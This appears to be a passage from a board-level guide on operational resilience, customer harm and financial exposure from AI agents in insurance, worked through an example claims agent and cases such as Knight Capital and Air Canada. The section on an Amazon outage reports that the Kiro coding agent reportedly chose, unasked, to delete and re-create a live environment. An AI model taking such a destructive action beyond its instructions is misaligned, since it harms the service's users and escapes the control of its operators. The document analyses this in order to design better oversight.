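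A recovery time objective is set within the impact tolerance. APRA's *CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2024), an earlier edition of its guide, separated the longest time a service may be unavailable from the time allowed to recover the technology behind it. An insurer could restore its agent on schedule after two days and still have a backlog of thousands of claims. It could also miss the recovery time objective without exceeding the tolerance, if enough staff were available to pay customers while the agent was down. When a manager reports that "recovery was within target", a director should ask whether the target was the recovery time objective or the impact tolerance.

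Terms also vary between countries. DORA's chapter on *ICT risk management* makes the management body responsible for setting a "risk tolerance level" for technology risk, which is closer to risk appetite than to the PRA's impact tolerance. A group with insurers in London and Dublin could therefore have two boards using similar words for different limits.

### When the service keeps running and is wrong

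The method works best when a service stops completely. If the model supplier has an outage, payments stop, customers complain and the start of the disruption is clear. But an agent can keep paying 10,000 claims a day on time and get 500 of them wrong, and a report on speed and availability would not show the errors.

Operational resilience rules formally cover services that keep running but produce poor results. The PRA states that a service which continues with "insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance. Under the FCA's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements*, companies should consider any loss of data integrity when they set that tolerance. DORA required European Union supervisors to draft testing standards that cover scenarios in which the quality of an important function falls to an unacceptable level. But regulators wrote about integrity mainly with corrupted data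 in mind. If an insurer's claims agent misreads the policy wording on water damage, it may make a wrong payment while every record in the database, including that of the payment, is accurate.

Time limits are also harder to apply, because the insurer can find out when the wrong decisions began only by looking back, and the four days may have passed before anyone looks. Under CPS 230, an Australian insurer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The 24-hour deadline for reporting a disruption outside tolerance does not mention awareness, so on a literal reading an insurer could miss it before discovering that anything was wrong.

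Boards can reduce the problem by including accuracy in the tolerance. The PRA suggests that a company might set its tolerance as a minimum percentage of normal capacity, below which it must not fall for longer than a specified time. The insurer could count only correct decisions towards that capacity, and set a limit of two days with fewer than 97% of small claims settled correctly. It would need the daily sample of rechecked claims to monitor this limit, because the agent's own records would show every payment as successful.

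### The harm window

The harm window is the time from an agent's first wrong action to the moment somebody stops it. It gives a rough estimate of the damage:

Harm ≈ (actions per hour × share that are wrong × hours to notice, decide and stop × harm per wrong action) + cost of repair

The first three factors give the number of wrong actions, which is often all a resilience paper needs. Suppose a supplier's update on a Friday evening causes the claims agent to get one claim in twenty wrong, or about 21 of the 417 it settles each hour. The following week might go like this:

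| Stage | Hours | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing: a handler spots a pattern in Monday's complaints | 66 | 1,375 |
| Deciding: managers argue over whether the fault is real | 4 | 83 |
| Stopping: the specialist agents keep paying after the main one stops | 2 | 42 |
| Total | 72 | 1,500 |

Halving the time it takes to notice the fault would spare nearly 700 customers, compared with about 20 for halving the time it takes to stop the agent. Companies tend to rehearse stopping an agent because that is easy to practise. DORA also requires alert thresholds that start the response automatically, which shorten detection, the longest stage. If reviewers checking a daily sample noticed the fault within 24 hours, and the other stages took as long as before, the number of customers affected would fall from 1,500 to about 625.

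A board can also use the formula to work out how quickly the insurer must stop a fault. If the board decides that no single fault should affect more than 1,000 customers, and a fault affects one claim in twenty, the insurer has two days to notice it, decide what to do and stop the agent. If the fault affects one claim in four, the insurer has less than ten hours. Management can then say whether its monitoring is fast enough. If it isn't, the board can pay for better monitoring or reduce the number of claims the agent settles in a day.

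The formula is crude. It assumes a steady error rate, but an agent that misreads a new kind of claim may make few mistakes until a storm brings thousands of such claims. It also leaves out harm that continues after the agent stops. A customer who was wrongly paid nothing goes without the money until the insurer finds the case, and by then the wrong record may have affected her next premium. The formula is least useful for an agent that does great damage in a single action.

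### An outage at Amazon

The best-known case of such damage involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suffered a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 after engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". It reported that the agent decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

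Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. By its account, the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions, and prompted no customer to contact Amazon. AWS has not published its internal report on the cause, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

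The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon disputed that AI was the cause, but not that Kiro made the change. It is right that an engineer with the same access could have done the same damage. But if the *Financial Times* is correct, nobody told the agent to delete anything, and few engineers would choose to repair a live service that way. Misconfigured access determined how much harm was possible, but the agent selected the action. A board told only that the cause was "user error" might approve more training for engineers, when the useful remedy is to narrow the agent's effective authority.

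The incident was also minor by the regulators' standards, because Cost Explorer would hardly count as an important service and customers can wait 13 hours to see their spending. A coding agent with the same access to an insurer's payment system could stop every claim, including the urgent ones that staff were handling themselves.

In terms of the formula, Kiro took one wrong action and nearly all the harm came during the repair, so noticing faster would have helped very little. For agents that can delete or rebuild systems, the company has to rely on approval before irreversible steps and on backups that the agent cannot reach. DORA already requires financial companies to restore their backup data on systems separate from the original ones. The insurer should check whether its coding agent holds credentials for both sets of systems.

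Simpler automation can cause worse outages than AI tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also mentions an earlier AWS outage, in October 2025, that the company blamed on a bug in its automation software. A resilience map that listed only AI systems would have missed that software.

### Fallback capacity

The usefulness of a stop control depends on how well the firm can carry on without the agent. Since introducing its agent, the insurer has kept enough handlers to settle 1,500 small claims a day, or about 38 people at the old rate of 40 claims each. Customers still submit 10,000 a day, so each day without the agent adds 8,500 claims to the backlog, which reaches the insurer's tolerance of 34,000 at the end of the fourth day.

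| Unpaid claims at the end of | Ordinary week | After a storm that doubles claims | Agent stopped only for the 500 claims a day with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 8,500 | 18,500 | 0 |
| Day 2 | 17,000 | 37,000 | 0 |
| Day 3 | 25,500 | 55,500 | 0 |
| Day 4 | 34,000 | 74,000 | 0 |

Both British regulators want the tolerance to hold at peak demand, and after a storm the insurer would exceed it on the second day. The four-day figure also understates how long customers would wait. A claim that arrived at the end of day four would have 34,000 others ahead of it, and if the agent stayed off and staff took claims in order, the customer would wait more than three weeks.

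Restarting the agent does not clear the backlog, because 10,000 new claims arrive every day. At its £3 million daily limit, the agent could settle about 15,000 claims of average size. Staff could settle another 1,500, so the insurer would need just over five days to catch up. During that time, the insurer would be running the agent at its highest volume immediately after a failure, when it has least reason to trust the agent.

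A partial stop avoids most of this. If reviewers know that the fault affects only the water damage rule, the insurer can send those 500 claims a day to its handlers and let the agent settle the rest. This works only if the payment system can block one type of claim and the diagnosis is correct. When nobody knows what a supplier's update changed, the safe choice is to stop the agent completely.

The insurer then has to choose between running the faulty agent for another day, which means 500 wrong decisions, and stopping it for a day, which means 8,500 customers wait longer. For a day or two, waiting is usually the smaller harm, because the insurer can pay a late claim in full but may never find every wrong decision. By the fourth day, it is less clear which harm is smaller. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can be worse than suspending it, and that a tolerance should not force a company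 into inappropriate actions. The FCA allows a company to resume a degraded service if this benefits customers more than keeping it closed until the repair is complete. For instance, the insurer might restart the agent for claims under £100 and leave the others to staff.

Managers can extend the four days by spending more. To keep the backlog under 34,000 for ten days, the insurer would need to settle 6,600 claims a day without the agent, which would take 165 handlers at the old rate. Employing them permanently would remove much of the saving that justified the agent. Contractors cost less in an ordinary month, but they need training and may be hard to find in the week after a storm. The insurer could instead pay small claims using a few fixed rules and accept some wrong payments, as long as it has written and tested the rules beforehand. CPS 230 requires Australian companies to set a minimum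 level of service during a disruption. This insurer has set its minimum at 15% of normal, a figure that the directors who approved the agent's budget may never have seen.

### One model supplier

The fallback matters more when the insurer rents its model from a supplier, because the insurer cannot repair the model itself. The PRA expects companies to stay within their impact tolerances even when a service depends on outside suppliers, and it holds them responsible if a supplier fails. A five-day outage at the model's supplier would leave 42,500 claims unpaid and put the insurer outside its tolerance, even if its own staff performed well.

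Services that share a model may fail together. If the insurer's customer helpline runs on the same model as the claims agent, an outage stops both payments and the agent that would have explained the delay. Handlers would have to answer calls as well as settle claims, so they would settle far fewer than 1,500 claims a day. Each service could look safe if the resilience report assessed it separately. The FCA therefore tells companies to consider the combined effect of disruptions to services that rely on common resources.

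A large company should probably have a second supplier as a backup, but maintaining one takes work. The same instructions may produce different decisions on another model, so the insurer would have to test the replacement on thousands of past claims, keep it up to date with policy changes, and send it a small share of live claims to prove that it works. Both suppliers may also run on the same cloud provider, and the PRA wants companies to understand this kind of dependence on a supplier's own suppliers. A second model also protects better against an outage than against a mistake that both models make.

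Contracts give boards limited protection. Rockman, McQuillen and colleagues (2026) summarise APRA's April 2026 letter on AI in *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management*. They report that companies often depend on a few AI providers and have contracts that do not adequately cover audit rights or changes to the model. The revised CPS 230 exempts companies from some contract terms with suppliers such as central banks and payment schemes, but AI suppliers are not on the list in Bright Law's *Operational risk management CPS 230 amendments*. An Australian insurer whose claims depend on a rented model would therefore need the full terms, including APRA's right to visit the supplier and the insurer's right to end the arrangement. A very large AI company may be unwilling to grant these terms to a medium-sized insurer, whose board would then have to decide whether the agent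 may run a critical operation at all.

Other insurers probably rent the same model, and they would all be looking for contractors in the same week. Shared dependence was a main theme of nine roundtables on frontier AI that APRA and ASIC held in June and July 2026, with more than 600 people from over 380 companies and other organisations. APRA and ASIC's *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026) records participants' concern that an incident at one company could disrupt the whole sector because companies rely on the same cloud services, AI model providers and open-source software. Participants wanted companies to prove that fallback arrangements work under time pressure. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* raises the question of whether a company that complied with CPS 230 still does once it adds AI to its map of dependencies.

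The roundtables are weak evidence about agents because the regulators were summarising what companies said about themselves, and most of the discussion concerned criminals using AI to attack faster. The joint paper mentions unintended actions by companies' own agents only briefly. But the participants' advice on timing applies to both problems. They wanted boards to decide on shutdown, recovery and communication before an incident, and the paper treats it as a priority gap if a company would be debating key decisions for the first time during one. For the insurer, those decisions include who may restart the agent on day three despite a known fault, which customers the 38 handlers should pay first, and how many wrong payments the company will accept to keep the backlog below 34,000.

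## Harm to customers

A limit of 34,000 unpaid claims gives a customer's cracked phone screen the same weight as a family's loss of hot water. It also leaves out anyone whose valid claim the agent has already refused, because it covers only people waiting for an answer. A board therefore needs to count the customers who lost something through the company's mistakes and find out what they lost.

### Five measures

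Suppose the insurer has not yet moved refusals from the claims agent to its handlers, and after a supplier's update the agent wrongly refuses 0.5% of all claims, or 50 people a day. If the insurer learns of the fault only from complaints, 28 days later, the agent will have wrongly refused 1,400 people.

| Measure | What management counts | The insurer after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Number | People who got a wrong outcome | 1,400 |
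| Severity | What they lost or went without | £200 on average, but for some a boiler repair |
| Reversibility | How far the company can restore what they lost | It can pay the money, but a month without heating has already happened |
| Vulnerability | People who were badly placed to cope | Perhaps 700 |
| Time to notice | Days from the first wrong outcome to its discovery | 28 |

An average hides the worst cases, so the insurer should report how many customers were harmed at each level of severity. It could count separately the people who were inconvenienced, those who lost money they could spare and those who went without something essential. A single score would be easier to read, but it could improve because the agent lost fewer claims for umbrellas, even as more families went without heating.

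The 700 vulnerable customers are an estimate. The FCA has found that around half of UK adults show at least one characteristic of vulnerability, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Duty And Vulnerable Customers* (2026). Mondaq's *AI, Vulnerability and Customer Outcomes* gives a figure of 59%, from research for The Payments Association, an industry body. The definition covers poor health, low financial resilience, limited skills and events such as bereavement. The insurer can't use so broad a category to decide whom to help first, so the board should also ask for a narrower count, such as customers already in financial hardship.

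### Why harm needs its own limit

The 1,400 refusals save the insurer £280,000. It would normally pay out £56 million over the same 28 days, so its financial reports would show claims costs 0.5% lower than expected, which most directors would welcome. The fault would also breach none of the limits the insurer has considered so far, provided the agent made no other mistakes.

| Limit | Effect of 50 wrong refusals a day |
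|---|---|
| £1,000 per claim | None, because a refusal pays nothing |
| £3 million in total payments a day | Payments fall slightly |
| At least 97% of small claims settled correctly | The agent settles 99.5% correctly |
| No more than 1% of small claims wrong over a year | The error rate is half the limit |

A limit of 1,000 customers harmed by any one fault would work better, although the insurer would reach it on day 20 without knowing. The board could add a stricter limit for serious harm, such as 20 customers left without something essential. If one wrong refusal in ten is that serious, the agent seriously harms five customers a day and reaches the limit on day four. Management then knows it has to find a fault of this size within four days.

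The limit determines when management must act and tell the board, and the company still owes every harmed customer a remedy. Some directors will object that the limit gives the company permission to leave 20 families without heating, but human handlers also refuse valid claims, and managers would stop taking a limit of zero seriously because it would be broken so often. Managers could also meet the limit by letting the agent pay nearly every claim, which would raise other customers' premiums. The board should therefore see overpayments alongside wrong refusals.

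### The Consumer Duty

In Britain, the main rule on customer harm in finance is the FCA's Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023. It requires companies to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA looks for good outcomes in four areas: products and services, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support. According to *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), a guide for insurers by the law firm TLT, the Duty applies equally to human and automated decisions.

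Any competent insurer knows that suppliers update models and that agents misread rules. The insurer would therefore struggle to call the harm unforeseeable, even though nobody there could have predicted that an update would change how the agent reads the clause on water damage. The Duty doesn't require a company to prevent every loss. For example, an insurer may still refuse a flood claim under a policy that clearly excludes floods.

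At least once a year, the board must review and approve an assessment of whether customers are getting good outcomes, and agree on action where they are not. Annual averages can hide an agent's faults. The insurer receives 3.65 million small claims a year, so 1,400 wrong refusals would be only 0.04% of the total and would barely change the average. The assessment should therefore list each fault separately, with the five measures for each.

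The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans no extra rules for AI and relies on its existing ones. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned on AI in retail finance, found this framework sound. Companies wanted to know how to interpret the existing rules as they automated more, but had not asked for different ones. Neither the FCA's Consumer Duty nor the review specifies an acceptable error rate, so each board has to set its own.

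According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review suggests that companies could automate routine, easily reversed tasks and keep stronger human control over actions that are high in value or matter to customers' outcomes. This supports the insurer's fuller schedule entry, which lets the agent pay claims but leaves refusals to people.

In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that companies using AI responsibly tested outcomes for different kinds of customers and monitored live results to fix problems quickly. One company tested AI-drafted replies to complaints on a sample of customers before using them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Other companies deployed tools before setting up governance,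 and their staff had no clear way to escalate risks that emerged.

These examples create no new requirements, and they may come mostly from systems less autonomous than the claims agent. In a Bank of England and FCA survey described in the Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 companies that answered in full had deployed agents, but most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out.

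In November, the FCA said companies that use AI agents must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The company and its senior managers remain responsible even if a supplier built the system, and the FCA can fine companies or ban individuals. An insurer that took 28 days to notice its agent's mistakes would struggle to show that it controlled the risk in real time.

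The Legal 500 reports that the FCA also intends its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. The insurer might therefore have to report the 50 wrong refusals even if a handler caught them before the letters went out and nobody was harmed.

### ASIC's review in Australia

Australia has no equivalent of the Consumer Duty, although insurers need a licence to handle claims and must do so efficiently, honestly and fairly. In October 2024 ASIC published a review of how 23 licensed companies in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice governed their use of AI. As of December 2023, they had 624 uses of AI in operation or development. Nearly half of the companies had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even fewer companies had a policy on telling consumers about AI. ASIC warned that companies might adopt AI faster than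 they learned to govern it.

The review's data predate the widespread use of agents, so it is now mainly of historical interest. ASIC's 2026 roundtables with APRA barely covered companies' own agents. Australian boards therefore have less guidance than British boards on agents that harm customers, but Australian directors still owe the duty of care that ASIC enforced at Star.

### Why complaints arrive late

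The 28 days in the example are easy to reach. Suppose one wrongly refused customer in ten complains, about two weeks after the refusal. The insurer then receives five extra complaints a day beyond its usual 40. Nobody would notice five more, because daily totals normally vary by about six in either direction. Over a week, the extra 35 are about twice the normal variation, and an attentive analyst might spot them. If managers take another week to read the complaints and agree that the agent is at fault, four weeks have passed.

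Complaints also give a biased picture, because people complain only if they suspect a mistake and have the time and confidence to challenge it. Many customers will accept a refusal letter that quotes a policy clause because it looks authoritative. In the research that Mondaq cites, vulnerable customers gave up on payments and other banking tasks over three times as often as other people because a digital tool did not work for them. That research did not cover claims, but it suggests that the customers an agent harms most may give up rather than complain.

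AI may make complaints even harder to interpret. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, discussing *The Mills Review*, tells companies to prepare for more complaints written with AI and to make sure they don't miss genuine harm among them. AI could also help hesitant customers complain, so the bias might shrink as the number of complaints grows. A board could not tell from that number whether the bias had shrunk.

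Companies should still read complaints closely, because customers notice faults that nobody thought to test for. But they should not rely on the number of complaints to show how many people the agent has harmed.

### What to measure instead

**Rechecking refusals.** An insurer can find the fault much sooner by sampling refusals instead of all claims. A random sample of 200 from the day's 10,000 claims would contain only one wrong refusal on average. If the agent refuses 400 claims a day, including the 50 valid ones, a random sample of 40 refusals would contain about five mistakes, with less than a one in 200 chance of containing none. One reviewer could check all 40 in a working day, at ten minutes each. The insurer would probably discover the fault within a day or two, after the agent had harmed 50 or 100 people instead of 1,400. The reviewer should decide each claim before seeing the agent's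 reason, to reduce automation bias.

**Differences between groups.** An overall error rate can hide a serious problem for a few customers. Suppose 1,000 of the daily claims come from people who write in poor English, and 40 of the 50 wrong refusals fall on them. Their error rate is 4%, about 36 times the rate for everyone else. The reviewer's general sample might include only a handful of these customers, so the insurer should also sample them separately. It should compare the groups' rates of wrong refusals, since a group might have more refusals overall because it buys policies with narrower cover.

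Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them, and neither staff nor software can reliably identify vulnerable customers. The FCA found that some payments companies relied too much on staff judgement and recorded vulnerability inadequately. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA also warned against relying on language models to spot signs of vulnerability without proper testing. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a company that kept a live list of such signs, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a person's help. The insurer could test a similar list by submitting fictional claims that contain the signs.

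If reviewers overturn many of the agent's refusals when customers appeal, something is probably wrong. It is harder to tell how large the problem is, as a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth shows. In November 2023 the estates of two dead patients sued the company over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long elderly patients will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program's estimates to cut off payment against the advice of patients' doctors. One of the patients, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle, and his family paid about $150,000 for his care.

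According to the complaint, more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversals would show that 18 refusals were wrong, but they would be almost no evidence about the other 9,980, since patients with strong cases may be the most likely to appeal. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's rate of refusing care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. That increase is worrying, but it also doesn't establish how many refusals were wrong.

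UnitedHealth says it does not use the program to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims because federal law on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, overrode them. He let claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

The insurer's board should see how many claims the agent refused, what share of those customers appealed and what share of the appeals succeeded. If few customers appeal, management should check whether they know they can. Rechecking refusals that nobody appealed would show how many of them were wrong, which is missing from the UnitedHealth figures.

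### Who answers for what an agent says

An agent can also harm customers by giving them wrong information. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued, but linked to a page of the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt applied after he flew, and the airline refused to give him the reduction.

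Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The customer, Moffatt, won C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

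The decision does not bind other courts, but regulators in Britain take the same position. Several of them say in a joint paper that none will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*.

Responsibility may be harder to assign when the customer also uses an agent. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA wants companies to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. For example, a customer's agent might accept £120 for an insurance claim worth £200 because it was told to settle quickly. The insurer could cite the acceptance but would still owe the customer fair treatment under the Consumer Duty.

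### Putting it right

Within a few months, an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words had been misleading, yet he still had to go to the tribunal to be compensated. A board should ask how many other customers received the same answer, which the tribunal did not need to ask to decide one traveller's claim.

Under the Consumer Duty, a company that finds, from any source, that its acts or omissions have caused customers foreseeable harm must act to correct it without waiting for customers to seek redress, and must pay redress where appropriate. For the insurer, finding the 1,400 people takes longer than paying them. The agent refused 11,200 claims in the 28 days, and rechecking them at ten minutes each would take ten reviewers about 25 working days. A customer whom the agent refused on the first day could wait nine weeks for the money.

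The insurer can shorten the review if it knows which rule the agent misread, because reviewers can start with the refusals that cite that rule. It should not use the same agent to recheck the refusals, since the agent might repeat its mistake. A different model could rank them by how likely they are to be wrong, while people make the final decisions and handle customers in hardship first.

Paying the £200 does not always cover a customer's full loss. Some customers will have borrowed to replace a boiler or missed work because they had no phone, so the insurer should ask about further losses when it writes to them. Redress can therefore cost more than the £280,000 that the refusals saved. The insurer also has to correct its own records and any claims database it shares with other insurers.

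Management should report how many affected customers it has identified, reached and paid, and the longest wait so far. "Remediation complete" may mean only that the insurer has posted 1,400 letters, some to old addresses.

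## Financial exposure

Besides redress, an agent's mistakes can cost the insurer fines, legal bills and payments to people who are owed nothing. Directors will probably want one figure for all this, and managers will probably offer the average annual cost. That average can make a routine expense look as serious as a fault that could use up a year's profit.

### Expected loss and tail loss

Expected loss is the average cost of a risk over a long period, calculated by multiplying how often something goes wrong by how much it costs each time. Suppose the claims agent pays £200 on one claim in a thousand where nothing is due. That makes ten wrong payments a day, which cost £2,000, or £730,000 a year.

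If these mistakes are independent, meaning that one wrong payment makes another no more likely, the total loss changes little from year to year. A count of independent errors typically varies by about its square root, so 3,650 wrong payments a year would vary by about 60. The loss would be within about £24,000 of £730,000 in 19 years out of 20, so the insurer can budget for it.

Tail loss is the cost of rare, very bad outcomes. Suppose that about once in ten years a fault makes the agent misspend every payment for three days. The insurer loses £2 million a day, or £6 million in all, which averages £600,000 a year.

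| | Independent errors | One fault in every payment |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | £730,000 | £600,000 |
| Cost in most years | About £730,000 | Nothing |
| Cost in a bad year | About £750,000 | £6 million |

A board that ranked these risks by their averages would put the independent errors first, and the insurer would not soon learn from its own experience that this ranking was wrong. Even if the one-in-ten estimate is exactly right, the insurer has a 35% chance of seeing no such fault in a decade and a 26% chance of seeing two or more.

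The two risks also need different remedies. Halving the ordinary error rate would save £365,000 a year but do nothing about the fault. Noticing the fault in three hours instead of three days would cut its cost from £6 million to £250,000, because the loss grows with the harm window. A fault in every payment should be easy to notice, since any payment a reviewer rechecked would be wrong, but it could still last three days if nobody checked payments over a long weekend. A fault in one payment out of twenty would be harder to spot, but it would take 60 days to cost £6 million.

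### When errors are not independent

The £6 million fault is a common-cause failure, like the misread rule on water damage. Such failures also make calculations of how well a company's checks protect it less reliable.

Suppose the insurer has a second AI system check the agent's payments. The agent gets one payment in a hundred wrong, and the checker misses one error in a hundred. If their failures are independent, one payment in 10,000 goes out wrong, which is one a day. If both run on the same model and fail on exactly the same claims, the checker catches none of the errors and 100 wrong payments go out a day.

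Real systems usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Nuclear engineers estimate the effect by assuming that some fraction of failures, called the beta factor, affects both systems together. If that fraction is 10%, shared failures cause about ten wrong payments a day and unrelated mistakes cause fewer than one. The total is about eleven times what the independent calculation predicts. The insurer would therefore gain more from a checker that works differently, such as a person or a set of fixed rules, than from a more accurate version of the same model.

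### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had a 45-minute failure that is one of the best-documented common-cause failures in finance. Its order router, SMARS, was conventional automation that predates today's AI agents, but it sent orders to the market without a person approving each one. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

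Knight's SMARS system split each customer's order into smaller ones. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was designed to stop Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, and the code reused a switch that had previously turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

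On 1 August the eighth server received orders with the switch turned on. Power Peg started up and, without its counter, kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

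Knight had several chances to prevent the loss or reduce it:

- **Warning emails.** From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.
- **A limit that stopped nothing.** The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could halt trading.
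- **Monitoring that relied on people.** Senior staff saw the position growing, but the monitoring screen did not show the limits or generate alerts, and it ran behind when trading was heavy.
- **No plan for an incident.** Staff tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

If the insurer's daily total of £3 million existed only in the delegation schedule, it would be as useless as Knight's $2 million limit. The engineer who tests the limit on each payment should therefore test the daily total as well.

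Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data to generate prices and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A worst-case estimate based on that loss would have been about sixty times too small. After a small loss, a board should ask how large it could have been if nobody had noticed for another hour or day.

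Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets, according to the SEC (2013). The rule required the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC found the statement defective, although the wording was an unintended drafting error. Eleven months after the fault, Knight's parent company combined with a competitor.

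### Zillow

Zillow's home-buying business failed for a similar reason, but over months instead of minutes. The American property website used software to forecast house prices, bought homes directly from owners, then repaired and resold them. The forecasting software also predates today's agents, and Zillow's staff took part in the purchases.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a shortage of repair capacity. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty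 of forecasting house prices.

The size of the loss depended on the errors going in the same direction. Suppose a company buys 10,000 homes and misjudges the value of each by $20,000, too high or too low at random. Most of the errors cancel out, and the net error is typically about $2 million. If one flaw in the forecast makes the company overpay by $20,000 on every home, it loses $200 million. In both cases, each purchase could look reasonable on its own.

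Zillow was slow to learn of its mistakes because it found out what a home was worth only when it went to sell it. By then it owned thousands more, and signing no new contracts could not undo those purchases. Shareholders who sued alleged that the company had raised its offers above the software's figures to buy more homes. If so, management's growth target helped cause the mistakes, and better forecasting software alone would not have prevented them.

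The claims agent could fail in the same slow way. If it overpaid every claim by 5%, the insurer would lose £100,000 a day, or £36.5 million a year, without coming near the daily limit. Managers would probably notice only if they rechecked a sample of claims.

### Estimating the range of losses

A board that wants more than an average can ask for a scenario analysis. Managers and specialists describe particular ways the agent could fail and estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The insurer's might look like this, with invented probabilities:

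| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss if noticed slowly | Loss if noticed quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent errors | Certain | £730,000 | £730,000 |
| Supplier's update makes one payment in twenty wrong | 25% | £2 million (20 days) | £200,000 (two days) |
| Fault makes every payment wrong | 10% | £6 million (three days) | £250,000 (three hours) |
| Criminals raise every payment to £1,000 and divert it to themselves | 2% | £9 million (three days at the daily limit) | £1.25 million (three hours) |

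The analysts then calculate the chance that the year's total loss exceeds various amounts. With slow detection, for instance, the total exceeds £5 million if either the fault in every payment or the fraud occurs. The chance that neither occurs is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88%, so the chance of losing more than £5 million is about 12%.

| Loss in a year above | If noticed slowly | If noticed quickly |
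|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 34% | 4% |
| £5 million | 12% | None of these scenarios |
| £8 million | 4% | None of these scenarios |
| £10 million | 0.7% | None of these scenarios |

These figures form a downward-sloping loss-exceedance curve when plotted with loss on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis. With more scenarios, analysts would simulate thousands of years instead of calculating by hand. The board can then state its risk appetite as a point on the graph, such as no more than a 5% chance of losing over £5 million in a year. The insurer stays within that appetite only if it notices faults quickly.

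The calculation treats the scenarios as independent, which they may not be. A supplier's update that causes one fault could also make the agent easier to trick, so the true chance of a loss above £10 million is probably higher than 0.7%.

### Too little data for a number

Many risk managers would object that the probabilities are guesses. Companies have not run agents for long and seldom publish their losses. A clean record proves little, because an agent that suffered one serious fault a year on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through three years without any. The record may not describe the system now in use, because a supplier can change the model. A precise-looking curve could lead directors to trust a figure that somebody guessed in a workshop.

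This is a good reason not to present £600,000 a year as a forecast. To show directors how uncertain the estimate is, management could say that the fault might happen anywhere from once in thirty years to once in three, which gives an average of £200,000 to £2 million a year. The £6 million is much firmer because it depends on how fast the agent spends and how long a fault could last, which the insurer can measure or control.

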